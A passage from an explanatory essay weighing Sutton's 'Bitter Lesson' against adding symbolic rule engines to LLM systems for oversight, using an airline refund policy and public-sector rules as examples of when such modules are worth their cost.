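Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a problem. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers who supply it, but holds back progress in the long run.

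GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning problems and GPT-5 solved 205, which fits this pattern. An older review partly fits it too. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) found that systems with logic built into the network met more of the field's goals, such as learning from little data, than other combinations did. They also described traditional symbolic reasoners as slow, cumbersome and unworkable at large scale.

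But Sutton's lesson doesn't count against everything in a symbolic module. He named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and a constraint solver is a search program. His target is hand-written knowledge about how to solve a problem, whereas R1 records what the airline has promised its passengers. A network might learn from millions of bookings that the airline can usually resell a seat within 11 days. That would be a good reason to change the policy, but until the airline does, a system that refunded passengers who gave 11 days' notice would be making mistakes.

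Sun's defenders can reply more broadly that Sutton's lesson concerns performance, while the argument from what people want concerns oversight. This is right, but performance still matters. Training a small model to write auditable Prolog lowered its accuracy, and an airline would reject a readable system that got many more cases wrong. Rudin's work suggests that readable models often lose little accuracy on structured data, so this is a smaller problem once the facts are in a form the engine can use.

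Sutton's lesson might also come to apply to oversight. If automated methods could reliably explain whole LLMs, reading a policy out of the weights might take less work than maintaining it in an engine, and Sun's argument would be much weaker.

### Where the price is worth paying

*Position* (2026), a paper on constraint problems, recommends adding symbolic components when people can state the hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Sun's argument also supports adding them when somebody may have to account for the decision, regardless of accuracy. Winikoff adds the practical condition that the organisation has the expertise, time and money to build the symbolic part.

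Tax assessments, eligibility for benefits and limits on who may approve a payment often meet these conditions. The rules are already in writing and usually change on known dates. A mistake can cost someone a month's income, and an official may have to defend the decision in court. The airline's refunds are a milder case, because a wrong refusal costs Ana the price of a ticket. But three rules take so little work to write and check that even a modest gain in oversight justifies them.

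Encoding rules in a separate engine is less worthwhile when they change every week, because staff have to revise and test the engine each time, while an LLM can follow a new instruction in its prompt. A separate module is also of little use where errors are harmless and nobody will ask for reasons, such as when an LLM suggests a subject line for an email.

*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) adds that a solver doesn't help when the model already answers reliably by itself. It also says a solver doesn't help when the formal language can't express what matters or the translation misrepresents it, because the solver then makes the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

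The airline would run into the second problem if it added a rule that refunds passengers for "genuine hardship". As with the physiotherapist's note, the LLM would make the real decision when it filled in "hardship = yes". The airline could narrow the rule to things that anyone can check, such as a death certificate or a hospital admission, and accept that it would turn away some deserving passengers. Or it could keep the broad wording and have an employee decide these cases and write down her reasons.
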